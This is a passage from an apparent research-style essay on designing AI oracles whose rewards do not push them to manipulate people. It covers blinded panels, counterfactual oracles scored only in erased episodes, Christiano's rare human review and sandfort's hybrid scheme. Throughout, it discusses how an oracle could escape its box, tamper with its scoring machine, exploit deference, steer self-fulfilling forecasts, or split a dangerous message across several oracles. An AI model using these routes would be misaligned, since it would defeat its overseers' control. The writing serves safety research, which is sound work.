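Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others that had seemed to show that people could question a model critically, because people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. In the part that tested factual knowledge, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and longer conversations went with more wrong answers. This pattern did not appear in the other part, where the questions were about long stories that participants didn't have time to read. The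 factual results fit a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy works well if the model is honest but gives no protection if it isn't.

These results are limited because the models date from 2023 and the evaluators were not specialists. Everyone in the main experiment also saw the model's answer, so we can't tell how well people would have done with research alone. Some of the extra confidence was reasonable, because failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right. A foundation would use a panel of specialists, who ought to do better, but its oracle would be far more capable than GPT-4, so the specialists would often be right to defer to it. The participants were also judging answers that were either right or wrong, which a grant panel can't do.

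Like the extra credit in the earlier example with three teams, deference distorts the oracle's choice only if some teams get more of it than others. Suppose that with probability d the panel simply declares the AI's pick to be the better of the two teams, and otherwise judges the work on its merits. If the pick would win an honest comparison with probability p, its expected reward is

d + (1 − d) · p.

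A panel is likely to defer more in fields it understands less. Suppose the best team would win 85 per cent of honest comparisons and works in a familiar field where d is 0.2. Its expected reward is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.85 = 0.88. Another team would win only 26 per cent of honest comparisons, but it works in an obscure field where d is 0.9. Its expected reward is 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.26, or about 0.93, so the oracle names this team instead of the best one.

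### Hiding the oracle's pick

The natural remedy is to hide from the judges which option the oracle chose. Wei Dai's "Overlooked Comment" entry in *Contest* does this for comments on LessWrong, a forum where readers vote comments up or down. The answer list is every existing comment, and the oracle must pick the one readers have most undervalued. Judges see its pick mixed with a few random comments, without knowing which is which, and say what score each should have. The oracle's reward is the judges' average score for its comment minus the comment's actual score.

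Hiding the pick works especially well here because the comment is already written. In the grant example, news of the oracle's choice could bring a team better recruits, but nothing the oracle does can change the text of an old comment. The random comments don't count toward the reward. They are there only to hide the pick, and they may do it poorly. If most comments on the forum are casual remarks and the oracle picks a closely argued one, the judges can guess which it was. The foundation would have a similar problem with two teams. If a judge assumes that the more impressive report is the oracle's choice and gives it extra credit for that, an impressive report becomes even more valuable to the oracle.

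The reward also favors the most undervalued comment, which is not always the best neglected one. If a comment has 10 points but deserves 40, the oracle gets a reward of 30 for picking it. If readers voted a mediocre comment down to −35 and the judges would put it at zero, the oracle gets 35. The oracle therefore picks the mediocre comment, even though it is hardly worth reading.

Another entry in *Contest* hides the oracle's opinion more thoroughly. People describe a million possible experiments, and the oracle ranks them all by how much practical knowledge each would produce. A program receives the ranking and draws three experiments at random. It stores which of the three the oracle ranked highest and which lowest, along with the oracle's overall top ten in random order, and deletes everything else. People carry out the three experiments, and independent experts rank them by how much people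 learned from them. The program reveals what it stored only after the experts have finished. The oracle earns its reward if it put the three in the same order as the experts, which would happen one time in six with a random ranking.

Under this scheme, neither the people running the experiments nor the experts know the oracle's assessment of each experiment, so they can't put extra effort into one because the oracle favoured it, or give it extra credit. The top ten can't affect the reward either, because nobody reads it until the experts have finished. The entrant pointed out another advantage, which is that people could carry out the three experiments before switching the oracle on, provided they can keep the results from it. This would help if the oracle could tell whether people had already done the experiments, but would not believe a promise to do them later.

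The scheme has two weaknesses. First, the answer is no longer very short. A full ranking of a million experiments carries about 18 million bits, and even the part the program reveals carries about 180, so people have to trust the program to delete the rest. Second, the reward depends very little on the top ten, which is the part of the answer people will use. The chance that any of the top ten is among the three experiments tested is about 3 in 100,000. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the result only if the program draws both of them, which happens about six times in a trillion. A perfect maximiser would still act on such a small difference in expected reward, but no real training process could detect it. If the oracle had any other reason to put a particular experiment in its top ten, it would lose almost no reward by doing so.

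These numbers look much better with 20 teams, since swapping neighbours would matter in about 1.6 per cent of draws. The foundation would have to fund three random teams for a year before it could fund one the oracle recommended, whereas in the random comparison one of the two grants goes to the oracle's choice straight away.

For the grant, the simplest way to make the scoring blind is to keep the random comparison and give the panel two unlabelled reports. In the earlier example with three teams, the weakest team, C, deserved 0.5 but got 0.8 because the panel knew the AI had picked it. With 0.8, C would beat either of the other teams, so the AI would get a reward of 1 for naming it. A blind panel would give C 0.5, which would lose to either team, so the AI would get no reward for naming C and would name the best team, A, instead.

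The teams also couldn't be told which one the AI endorsed, or that team could mention the endorsement in its report. Blinding would remove the useful effects of an announcement along with the harmful ones, since the team couldn't use the endorsement to attract good people.

### Apparent insight

Blinding doesn't help when a team would impress the panel anyway. Even without knowing which team the AI had picked, the panel would rank team 12's ordinary but well-presented work above team 7's better, more technical work.

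One entrant in *Contest* proposed dividing a collection of writing about how to align a powerful AI into short items, such as paragraphs. The oracle chooses the item that most deserves more thought, perhaps because it contains a dangerous assumption that nobody has noticed. A team of researchers studies that item for a period fixed in advance, maybe three months, and then rates its own progress against a sensible baseline. That rating is the oracle's reward. The entrant admitted that such an oracle would maximise apparent insight, not actual insight. The reply was that this will remain a problem until somebody can measure actual insight.

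The researchers in this proposal know that the oracle chose the paragraph and have just spent three months on it, both of which give them reason to rate their progress highly. Other judges could rate the results without knowing where the paragraph came from, but they would still be rating how insightful the results seemed. Adding a random paragraph for comparison wouldn't change this, because the judges would rate it by the same standard.

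Maximising apparent insight still captures much of the actual insight if the judges' errors are moderate. Suppose that the actual insight of 20 paragraphs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judges' ratings add an independent error of the same size. On average, the most insightful paragraph is then 1.87 above the mean in actual insight. The highest-rated paragraph is 2.64 above the mean in its rating, but only half that, 1.32, in actual insight. Choosing it therefore gives people about 70 per cent of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect measure would give.

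The calculation works only if rating errors are no more extreme than the real differences between paragraphs. A few paragraphs might lead to a result that looks like a spectacular breakthrough but is wrong, just as people have approved programs that passed all their tests but didn't work. If the list contains such a paragraph, the oracle will choose it every time, because no sound paragraph can match its rating. More judges help only if they make different mistakes, and people trained in the same field tend to be impressed by the same things.

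### Answers that a search can confirm

People can already measure what they want to know when an answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Wei Dai's "Bug Finder" entry in *Contest* asks the oracle for the most serious bug in a piece of software. The answer list pairs every location in the code with each of a few types of bug, such as a buffer overflow or insecure cryptography. Experts search the chosen location for the chosen type of bug, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a bug they find. A million lines of code and four types of bug give four million possible answers, or about 22 bits. A comment under the entry suggested that existing tools for locating faults could narrow down the list.

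The experts know where the oracle told them to look, so their review isn't blind, and they have no random location to compare it with. Blinding and a random comparison matter less here than they do for the foundation's grant panel, because the experts can show that a bug is real by making the program fail, while the panel has no similar test for bad research. The experts might still overestimate how serious a bug is, or mistake harmless code for a flaw because they trust the AI.

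Even this reward counts only what people find. If a bug has a severity of 10 but the experts have only a 30 per cent chance of finding it, pointing to it earns 3 on average. Pointing to a bug with a severity of 5 that they would find 90 per cent of the time earns 4.5, so the oracle points to that one. Users would probably want this, since pointing to a bug that the experts overlook doesn't help them.

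"Pre-Crime 2", also by Wei Dai, applies the same idea to crime and is probably the entry for which he shared the prize. The oracle's task is to locate evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. Its answer gives a position on the Earth's surface and a kind of place to search, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search there, and if they find enough evidence, they search whoever it implicates more intrusively. The reward depends on how serious a crime the second search uncovers. Wei Dai described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps meant to prevent catastrophes that threaten humanity.

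This answer list is far too long to review. If the positions are squares ten metres on a side and there are a hundred kinds of places, an answer carries about 49 bits. The confirmation is also weaker than for a bug. The investigators know that a powerful AI sent them, which may lead them to read ambiguous evidence as guilt, and a thorough enough search of almost anybody could turn up something suspicious. A body in a basement is hard to misinterpret, but the seriousness of a planned crime depends on what the suspect would have done, and nobody can find that out after an arrest.

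## What changes when answers are scored only in randomly chosen episodes?

Hiding the oracle's choice from the scorers stops them from giving it extra credit, but everyone else can still react to the answer. For example, a bank can fail because its depositors read that it would. To address this, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design, the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only in episodes where nobody reads its answer.

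An episode begins when a user asks about some quantity F that people will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle writes its answer, o. Then a random draw, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, decides what happens to the answer. With probability 1 − ε, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only afterwards does anyone read the answer. With the small remaining probability ε there is an erasure. In that case nobody reads the answer. A program stores it, waits until the value of F is known, and pays the oracle a score S(F, o) for accuracy. The reward is therefore

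R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The answers that people use never earn anything, but the oracle has to write each answer before it knows which kind of episode it is in.

The large reward V from the escape model drops out of the calculation, because the oracle is rewarded only in episodes where nobody reads its answer. The oracle doesn't need a list of reviewed answers and can write as much as people like, provided that it doesn't care what happens after its own episode.

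### Why the oracle gives an honest forecast

Because the draw is independent of the answer, the expected reward is ε · E(S(F, o) | E), where E stands for an erasure. The factor ε is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. What matters is that S is a proper scoring rule, a payment for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief. The usual example is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. If μ is the expected value of F in an erasure, the expected score is

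−Var(F | E) − (μ − o)².

The first term measures how uncertain F is. An oracle whose answers people read could improve this term by announcing something that makes the outcome easier to predict. In an erasure nobody reads o, so o affects neither the variance nor μ. Only the second term depends on o, and it is best when o = μ. The oracle therefore reports E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

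Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for other rules with this property. The reward is g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o), where g is a function whose graph curves upwards everywhere. On average, the oracle receives the height at μ of the tangent to the curve at o. A tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the oracle does best by choosing o = μ. With g(o) = o², the reward is the squared-error reward plus F², a term the oracle can't affect in an erasure.

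Suppose the regulator now asks for the probability that the bank stays open, which is 95 per cent without an announcement, and that publishing a forecast near zero causes a run, as "no" did, while one near 100 per cent calms depositors, as "yes" did. A predictor scored on published forecasts has an expected squared error of about 0.005 if it announces a 0.5 per cent chance of survival and about 0.01 if it announces 99 per cent, so it forecasts collapse. For a counterfactual oracle, the 0.5 per cent forecast has an expected error of 0.94, because there is no run in an erasure and the bank usually survives. The oracle's best answer is 95 per cent, with an expected error of 0.0475.

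The same method can produce a choice as well as a number. People can ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is, then score only the stated probability. If g also rises with o, an honest answer about an outcome with probability p earns g(p) on average. With g(o) = o², honest answers earn an average of 0.09 for a weather station with a 30 per cent chance of recording the most rain and 0.04 for one with a 20 per cent chance. The oracle therefore names the more likely station and gives its true probability. People can also ask several questions at once and add up the scores.

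All of this works only for questions that people can settle without seeing the AI's answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment during an erasure, or the answer can't be scored. Similarly, a forecast of team 7's score can be checked only if the foundation funds team 7 without having seen the forecast.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its input identified the company. In an erasure, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so the first company made 25 and the last made nothing. When people read the forecast, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70 per cent of 26 − i plus 60 per cent of the forecast.

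Company 20 has a baseline profit of 6. The trained oracle forecasts 6, people read it, and the company then makes

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

A predictor scored on forecasts that people read would not keep forecasting 6, because the result was 7.8. If it forecast 7.8 next time, the profit would be 8.88, and each further correction would close 40 per cent of the remaining gap to 10.5. The forecasts would settle at 10.5 because the forecast and the result, o, are equal there (o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o). That forecast is perfectly accurate and self-fulfilling, since the company earns 75 per cent more than it would have without a forecast.

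The researchers plotted squared error in erasures and in ordinary episodes against the number of erasures, the only episodes in which the network learned. The error fell to zero in erasures but not in ordinary episodes, because the network was forecasting what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts. Publishing a forecast b leads to a profit of 1.3b, so a fully trained network is off by 0.3b. Averaged over the 26 companies, its squared error is about 19.

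The experiment clearly shows the design's drawback but barely tests its safety. The network only had to learn 26 numbers and had no model of investors that it could have used to influence them. Each company also had only one self-fulfilling forecast, so even a predictor scored on published forecasts could not have chosen between outcomes, unlike the predictor that could either save the bank or ruin it.

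### Letting people supply the correct answer

A program can read stock prices from an exchange, but many of the earlier example questions depend on human judgement. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai explains how people can provide that judgement safely. They answer the question themselves without seeing the oracle's answer, which stays in protected storage until they have finished. A simple program then compares the two answers and scores the oracle by how close its answer is to theirs.

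Suppose the foundation has already funded team 7 and asks the oracle what score the panel will give the team's work. In an erasure, the panel reads the work and scores it 0.6 without seeing the oracle's forecast. If the oracle forecast 0.65, the program squares the difference and gives a reward of −0.0025. The panel can't defer to an answer it hasn't seen, so the deference that Recchia and colleagues measured can't affect the score. This is a stronger safeguard than giving judges two unlabelled reports, because those judges could still guess which one the oracle had chosen.

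The panel's mistakes remain, because an oracle that honestly forecasts the panel's opinion will repeat them. Comparing answers is also easy only when they are simple. A program can easily measure the distance between two numbers, but to compare two essays it would have to determine whether they make the same point. A crude measure would reward shared vocabulary, and a sophisticated one would be another judge that the oracle might fool.

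Wei Dai describes the design as a form of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the correct answers. An erasure means that the current episode has become a training example. The labels must come from a process that the oracle doesn't influence. The oracle also keeps learning while people use it, so that it can adjust when the world changes.

### Christiano's counterfactual oversight

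Paul Christiano proposed the same arrangement for supervising machines that act, such as those that trade assets or operate heavy equipment. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he imagines a system that has a very small chance, say 0.001 per cent, of consulting a person before each decision. When it doesn't consult the person, it predicts what they would have told it and acts on the prediction.

At that rate, a warehouse whose machines make a million decisions a day needs a person to review about ten of them. The reviewer can spend hours on a choice that the machine made in seconds, and a committee or even an electorate could replace the reviewer. Christiano would not reduce the probability to zero, because people who are never consulted forget what they are supposed to be doing, and because a system that understands people poorly needs examples of their decisions. A sophisticated system might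 need very few examples, since it could learn from other evidence that people don't want their boxes dropped.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares this with the usual approach of collecting labelled examples, training a system on them and then deploying it. The world may change after training, and the examples may contain coincidences that don't hold elsewhere. Labelling a random sample of the cases the system handles in use addresses both problems. If people draw the sample after the system has decided, and the system can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the training cases and the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others. Christiano thinks this is more than most applications need, and would be surprised if anyone ever had to use cryptographic random numbers for it.

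The guarantee is about averages, though, and one bad decision can matter more than the average. If reviewers look at 0.001 per cent of decisions, each decision has a one in 100,000 chance of being reviewed. That is enough to discourage a system whose only goal is a good score, because a bad decision can only lower its expected score, but it is almost no protection against a system that has another goal and needs to misbehave only once. The guarantee also covers only the moment of decision, when the two kinds of episode look the same. Afterwards they differ, because people read and act on the answer in only one kind.

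### Could the oracle attack the program that scores it?

Wei Dai at first wrote that an oracle scored this way couldn't cheat, because only a secure program doing a simple calculation would see its output. He later added a note that he had changed his mind. In the discussion under his post, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the program is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, and that it gives reward based on whatever result it records, whether or not the answer was right. Turner argued that making that machine very hard to attack is the same task as building a secure box, and that people would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

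One reply in the discussion was that the risk is at least much smaller than with human scorers. The stored answer is barely processed before the comparison, and the labels exist before anything has read the answer. This seems right for a forecast stored as one number of fixed length, which gives an attacker very few ways to influence the scoring. A long text gives it more, as does any computer the oracle can affect while it is still calculating its answer.

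A second reply distinguished two systems that training might produce. One tries to minimise the real distance between its answer and the label, and the other the number that the program records. The first has no reason to falsify the record, but the two behave identically in every episode where nobody cheats, so their scores don't show which one people have built. Even the first is not entirely safe, because it could reduce the distance by changing the label. For example, if it has forecast a profit of 6 and can get out of its box, it can make the profit 6. Participants concluded that people need an oracle that minimises the distance while ignoring any influence it has on the label, which one participant called a rather unnatural kind of agent. Whether training can produce an oracle with exactly that goal is a separate problem.

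### Learning from rare scores

Rare erasures also make learning slow. If ε is 1 per cent, an oracle that needs 500 scored examples has to answer about 50,000 questions. Raising ε speeds up learning but erases more answers that people wanted to read.

Michaël Trazzi raised two further problems. The first is that an untrained oracle answers more or less at random for a long time, and might by chance produce a message that persuades people to release it. This isn't very worrying, since a random page of text will almost certainly be gibberish. His second objection is stronger. If the oracle receives a reward of zero in every unscored episode, it may treat those zeros as real scores. Under the squared-error rule, a perfect forecast scores zero and every other forecast scores less, so an absurd answer that the oracle happened to try only in unscored episodes looks perfect.

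The remedy is to skip the learning step in unscored episodes rather than treat the zero reward as information. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network worked this way because it received feedback only during erasures. People can also train the oracle on historical data first and use erasures only to keep it up to date.

Training on historical data alone would leave open whether the oracle accounts for the effect of its own forecasts. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such data contain no cases in which the oracle's forecast affected the outcome, so a system that accounts for this effect would fit the data as well as one that ignores it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the same reason for expecting that a model trained only on the past might start to exploit its influence once it knows people are listening. Erasures provide at least some evidence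 on this question, because they reward forecasts that leave out the oracle's influence. Hudson and Treutlein's main objections to erasures are that they are expensive and slow, and that the oracle loses useful information by not learning from most episodes.

### Forecasts for a world in which nobody read them

The error in the company experiment points to a more basic objection. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig argues that asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer has a premise that is false once somebody reads it. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes what would have happened had nobody read it, rather than what will happen.

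His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. In his model, the startup has a 40 per cent chance if the oracle says nothing. A counterfactual oracle would say 40 per cent, but announcing that discourages people enough to reduce the chance to about 31 per cent. Announcing either 10 or 90 per cent would make that the true chance. An oracle scored on published answers would have to choose between self-fulfilling answers, and so would partly decide what happens to her company.

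Heitzig's alternative is to report a range by a fixed rule, so the oracle has nothing to choose. In the simplest version, one end of the range is the probability without an answer. The other end is the self-fulfilling value that people would reach if they kept announcing the latest estimate and updating it. Here the range would be 10 to 40 per cent, assuming that a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single numbers inside it would. The founder learns that her position is fragile, but she gets a much less precise answer.

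People shift their behaviour towards forecasts, even arbitrary ones. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants chose between taking one box and taking two in five consecutive rounds. An AI predicted each participant's choice, and its prediction was the same every round. When it predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because people's behaviour moved towards the prediction, but when it predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. So the size of the effect depends on what the AI predicts as well as on how many people listen.

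How much the objection matters depends on why people asked. Suppose a town wants to know how many people will drown in next week's flood. The oracle answers 200, the town evacuates, and nobody drowns. The forecast was wrong, but it was what the town needed. An oracle trying to be right after publication would have more trouble, because everyone would leave if it announced 200, and people would stay and drown if it announced zero. A warning should describe what would happen if nobody read it. But the founder deciding whether to quit her job needs a forecast of what will happen once she and her investors have read it.

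An honest forecast can also do damage by accident. If a struggling bank has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the month and a counterfactual oracle reports this, depositors may well start a run. The run doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to cause or avoid it.

### When there is more than one oracle

After an erasure, people still lack an answer, so they will be tempted to ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. If the first oracle expects it, that oracle forecasts a world in which its own answer is erased but the second oracle's answer is public. It is rewarded for estimating E(F | E₁), but people wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the forecast without influence from either oracle, where E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers.

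The company with a baseline profit of 6 shows how much this matters. Suppose two banks each have a counterfactual oracle with independent draws and an ε of 1 per cent, and the public reacts to either forecast in the way the experiment assumed. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people can still read the second oracle's answer 99 per cent of the time. If both oracles give the same forecast o, it has to satisfy

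o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o),

which gives about 10.4. A single predictor scored on published answers would have said 10.5. So a second oracle almost completely cancels the effect of the erasures, although both oracles follow the design exactly.

Hudson and Treutlein give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind, whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle responds to the other's forecast, and the only stable forecasts are self-fulfilling. If there are several, the oracles may settle on any of them. The same can happen with a single oracle if people repeatedly ask one question in different words, because the answers they read reveal much of what the erased answer contained.

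If every oracle used the same random draw, all their answers would disappear together, and both oracles in the example would go back to forecasting 6. A commenter on Wei Dai's post mentioned this coordination. It would be feasible within one organisation but difficult between competitors, who would each have to give up an answer whenever the shared draw required it. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the reliable solution is to have the oracle describe a world in which no oracles can exist. Nobody knows how to train for that, because no real episode takes place in such a world. Hudson and Treutlein also suggest describing a world in which a very simple oracle with fixed, known answers replaces the real one.

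### Who will control the labels?

The oracle is rewarded for matching a label that people produce after it answers, possibly much later. Wei Dai worried that a hostile party, such as a misaligned AI or an unfriendly government, might control the labels by then. An oracle that expected this would give whatever answer the hostile party would reward, and people would read that answer in the ordinary episodes.

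For a single number, the damage is roughly proportional to the risk. Suppose the honest forecast is 6, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a hostile party will seize the scoring system and set the label to 100. Under the squared-error rule, the best answer is the average, 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 100 = 6.94. Long texts scored by exact match are much more dangerous. If the oracle's best guess at what people will write has only a 0.5 per cent chance of matching, the oracle will instead write a message that the hostile party would reward with probability 1 per cent.

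The hostile party would need a reason to do this. It gives the reward in an erasure, where nobody reads the message, and benefits only in the episodes where people do read it, which from its point of view didn't happen. Only some kinds of reasoner would accept that bargain. Shorter episodes also help, because they leave less time for anyone to take over. Wei Dai listed this risk among several problems that erasure doesn't solve, and objected to Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion that their designs are "both safe and useful".

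### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

More recent work tries to remove the incentive without hiding any answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts but doesn't act, and acknowledges that even a purely predictive system could in effect choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) respond with what they call consequence-invariant training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that its forecasts cause after deployment can reward it, penalise it or affect its selection. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the model by comparing how accurate they were in use. This rules out the kind of selection that caused the problem in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

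The predictor treats a published forecast as set from outside. For the company with a baseline of 6, it would predict a profit of 7.8 if people asked about announcing 6, and 10.5 if they asked about announcing 10.5. A separate program then chooses which forecast to publish, using criteria that people wrote in advance and can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. This answers much of Heitzig's objection, since the predictor can describe the world in which people have read the answer without being rewarded for steering towards it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar use of the predictor to supervise another AI. If that AI proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer allows the patch only if the estimates are within safety limits.

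Bengio and colleagues base the safety case on a proof that, under stated assumptions, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training error before training begins. The second is the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The researchers have not measured either number, but they argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that the factor is modest because training never rewards harmful consequences. They leave out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and the interaction of several predictors, which also causes trouble for the erasure scheme.

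It is also unclear how the predictor would learn how an announcement affects the outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open question for his method, which needs the same kind of forecast. For each question, people publish one answer and see one result, so they never find out what the other answers would have caused. A counterfactual oracle doesn't need this information, because each erasure shows what happens when people read no answer.

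## Can a short answer list be combined with random scoring?

For many questions about what to do, erasing the answer leaves people with nothing to score. If nobody reads which team the oracle named, the foundation funds no team on its advice, and a year later the panel has no work to judge. Armstrong's solution in *Contest* is for people to commit in advance that, if the answer is erased, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. If the answer isn't erased, they read it and fund the team it names.

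A commenter called sandfort saw that the same idea could turn any low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one, and entered a general method for doing this in the contest. The oracle must still choose from a short list, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads its choice and people try a randomly drawn option instead.

The random draw is needed only when people have to try an option to find out how good it is. For example, they learn little about the research teams or policies they don't choose. But anyone can look up which weather station recorded the most rain by the end of the month, so the scoring program can mark any answer right or wrong without a draw.

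### A penalty the oracle can't avoid

In sandfort's recipe, the oracle names an option o from the list L, which has m options. If an erasure occurs, people draw an option l at random from the same list, carry it out and score it. The oracle then receives

R′(o) = R(l) if l = o, and −∞ if l ≠ o.

The penalty of minus infinity makes the scheme useless, although the entry doesn't include the calculation that shows this. Let r(o) be the expected score of option o when people carry it out after a random draw. Whichever option the oracle names, the draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/m. Its expected reward in an erasure is therefore

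(1/m) · r(o) + (1 − 1/m) · (−∞),

which is minus infinity for every option if the list has more than one. All the answers tie, so the oracle has no reason to prefer the best team to the worst.

Another entry in *Contest* uses an infinite penalty that the oracle can avoid by not answering. The oracle earns 1 for a mathematical proof that a checking program accepts, 0 for no answer and minus infinity for a false proof. It will submit a proof if it is certain of it, but even a one-in-a-billion chance of an error will keep it from answering. In sandfort's recipe, by contrast, no choice of answer protects the oracle from an unlucky draw.

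The repair is simple, though it isn't in the entry either. If people replace −∞ with any finite number x, the expected reward over all episodes is

ε · [r(o)/m + (1 − 1/m) · x].

Only r(o) depends on the answer, so the oracle chooses the option with the highest expected score. The value of x doesn't affect this choice, so it can be zero.

This works because every option has the same chance of being drawn. Suppose team C had an expected score of 0.50 and was drawn 10 per cent of the time, while team A had an expected score of 0.70 and was drawn only 5 per cent of the time. With x = 0, naming C would earn 0.05 in an erasure and naming A only 0.035. Anyone who wants an uneven lottery, perhaps because some options cost more to try, has to correct for it by giving more weight to the scores of rarely drawn options.

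### One test in 400 episodes

With 20 teams and an ε of 5 per cent, the foundation tests the oracle's chosen team in one of every 400 episodes (0.05/20). If x is zero, naming a team with an expected score of 0.70 earns an average reward of 0.00175, and naming one with an expected score of 0.60 earns 0.0015. That difference is enough to make an oracle choose the better team if it maximizes only this reward and can already predict the scores.

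The foundation gives one grant in 20 to a team drawn by lot, which only slightly lowers the average quality of the funded work. If the best team would score 0.70 and the average team 0.50, the drop is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. The original random comparison, by contrast, needs an extra grant for every question.

Random trials are much more harmful with other lists. In Wei Dai's "Evacuation!" entry in *Contest*, the oracle chooses which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster, and any set of neighbourhoods is a possible answer. A city with 20 neighbourhoods has about a million such sets, and a random one contains ten on average, so in an erasure the city would have to evacuate about half its people for no reason. A list of policies might include one that is useless and another that does permanent damage, and people would have to be prepared to carry out either.

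One benefit of this requirement is that before people accept a random draw from a list, they have to consider what each option would do if they carried it out. Reviewers who only check the options for hidden messages don't have to consider this.

Counting only the cases where a random draw matches a program's choice is an established method in news recommendation. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes how to test new recommendation programs this way without letting them choose articles for live readers. The method needs a record of visits in which the website showed each reader an article drawn evenly at random and noted whether the reader clicked. The program under test picks an article for each recorded visit. If it picks the article the reader saw, the result counts toward its score. Otherwise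 the test ignores the visit. Sandfort's recipe should have treated mismatches the same way.

With K articles, each visit is a match with probability 1/K, so collecting T matches takes K · T visits on average. Li and colleagues proved that the matched visits are statistically equivalent to a live trial if visits are independent and readers' tastes don't change over time. The method's results also agreed well with live tests on Yahoo's front page.

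A foundation has too little data to discard most of it, as Yahoo did. A system that needs 500 matches to learn which of 20 teams to name would need about 10,000 erasures, or about 200,000 questions at an ε of 5 per cent. At one question a week, this would take more than 3,800 years. The hybrid therefore suits only a system that has learned to predict people's judgements from other evidence.

Learning would be faster if the oracle forecast the score of every team, a variant that neither Armstrong's example nor sandfort's entry includes. A program would keep the 20 forecasts secret and release only the name of the team with the highest forecast. In an erasure, the foundation would fund a random team, and the program would score the oracle's forecast for that team by its squared error. The oracle would then learn from every erasure, or one episode in 20 instead of one in 400.

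The drawback is that this oracle loses less reward for misleading people. Suppose it has some outside reason to want team C named, and that teams A, B and C would score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. In the original hybrid, naming C instead of A lowers its expected reward by 0.20/400. In the variant, it could get C named by lowering its forecast for A to 0.60 and raising its forecast for C to just above 0.60. The squared errors add up to about 0.02, so it loses about 0.02/400, a tenth as much.

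### Asking twenty questions in an afternoon

The hybrid's main advantage, according to sandfort, is that people almost never have to work out its score. This matters because waiting for one score can hold up every question after it. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, people trust answers of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first half and reward the first oracle before starting the second. If neither oracle has been rewarded yet, each can supply half of a dangerous message, because both would gain from the release it brings about.

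Low-bandwidth oracles therefore have to answer one at a time, with each receiving its reward before the next one starts. If a score takes a year, 20 questions take 20 years. In the hybrid, an episode without an erasure ends as soon as the oracle has answered, so the operators can start the next one immediately. The entry proposes asking a series of oracles in this way and stopping at the first erasure. A series of n questions finishes without an erasure with probability

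(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The chance of completing a series of 20 questions is about 82 per cent if ε is 0.01, but only 36 per cent if ε is 0.05. With 20 options per question, a completed series gives people about 86 bits of advice in an afternoon.

Rarer erasures mean fewer tests of the named option, unless people test several options in each erasure. Suppose the foundation lowers ε from 0.05 to 0.01 but funds five random teams in each erasure instead of one. It still makes as many random grants and tests the named team equally often, in one episode in 400, but the series finishes 82 per cent of the time instead of 36 per cent.

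In sandfort's example, people ask each oracle in turn for advice on building a more effective processor. If an erasure occurs, they build a processor using the advice they have so far, and the processor's performance determines the score. According to the entry, following the complete series of answers is much safer than following an equally long answer from one oracle.

The eighth oracle can earn a reward only if the erasure occurs at the eighth question, and in that case nobody runs the ninth oracle. The eighth oracle's reward therefore never depends on what later oracles say, so the eighth oracle gains nothing by starting a dangerous message for them to finish.

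For the same reason, the oracles don't plan ahead when it would help. Suppose the first oracle can recommend a simple design or an ambitious one. With no further advice, a processor built from the simple design would score 0.5 and one built from the ambitious design would score 0.3. With a second good answer, the simple design would reach 0.6 and the ambitious one 0.9. The first oracle's reward comes from a processor built without the second answer, so it recommends the simple design and people end up with a processor that scores 0.6. People could reduce this problem by having engineers finish the design themselves after an erasure. If the engineers could get the ambitious design to 0.7 and the simple one only to 0.55, the first oracle would recommend the ambitious design.

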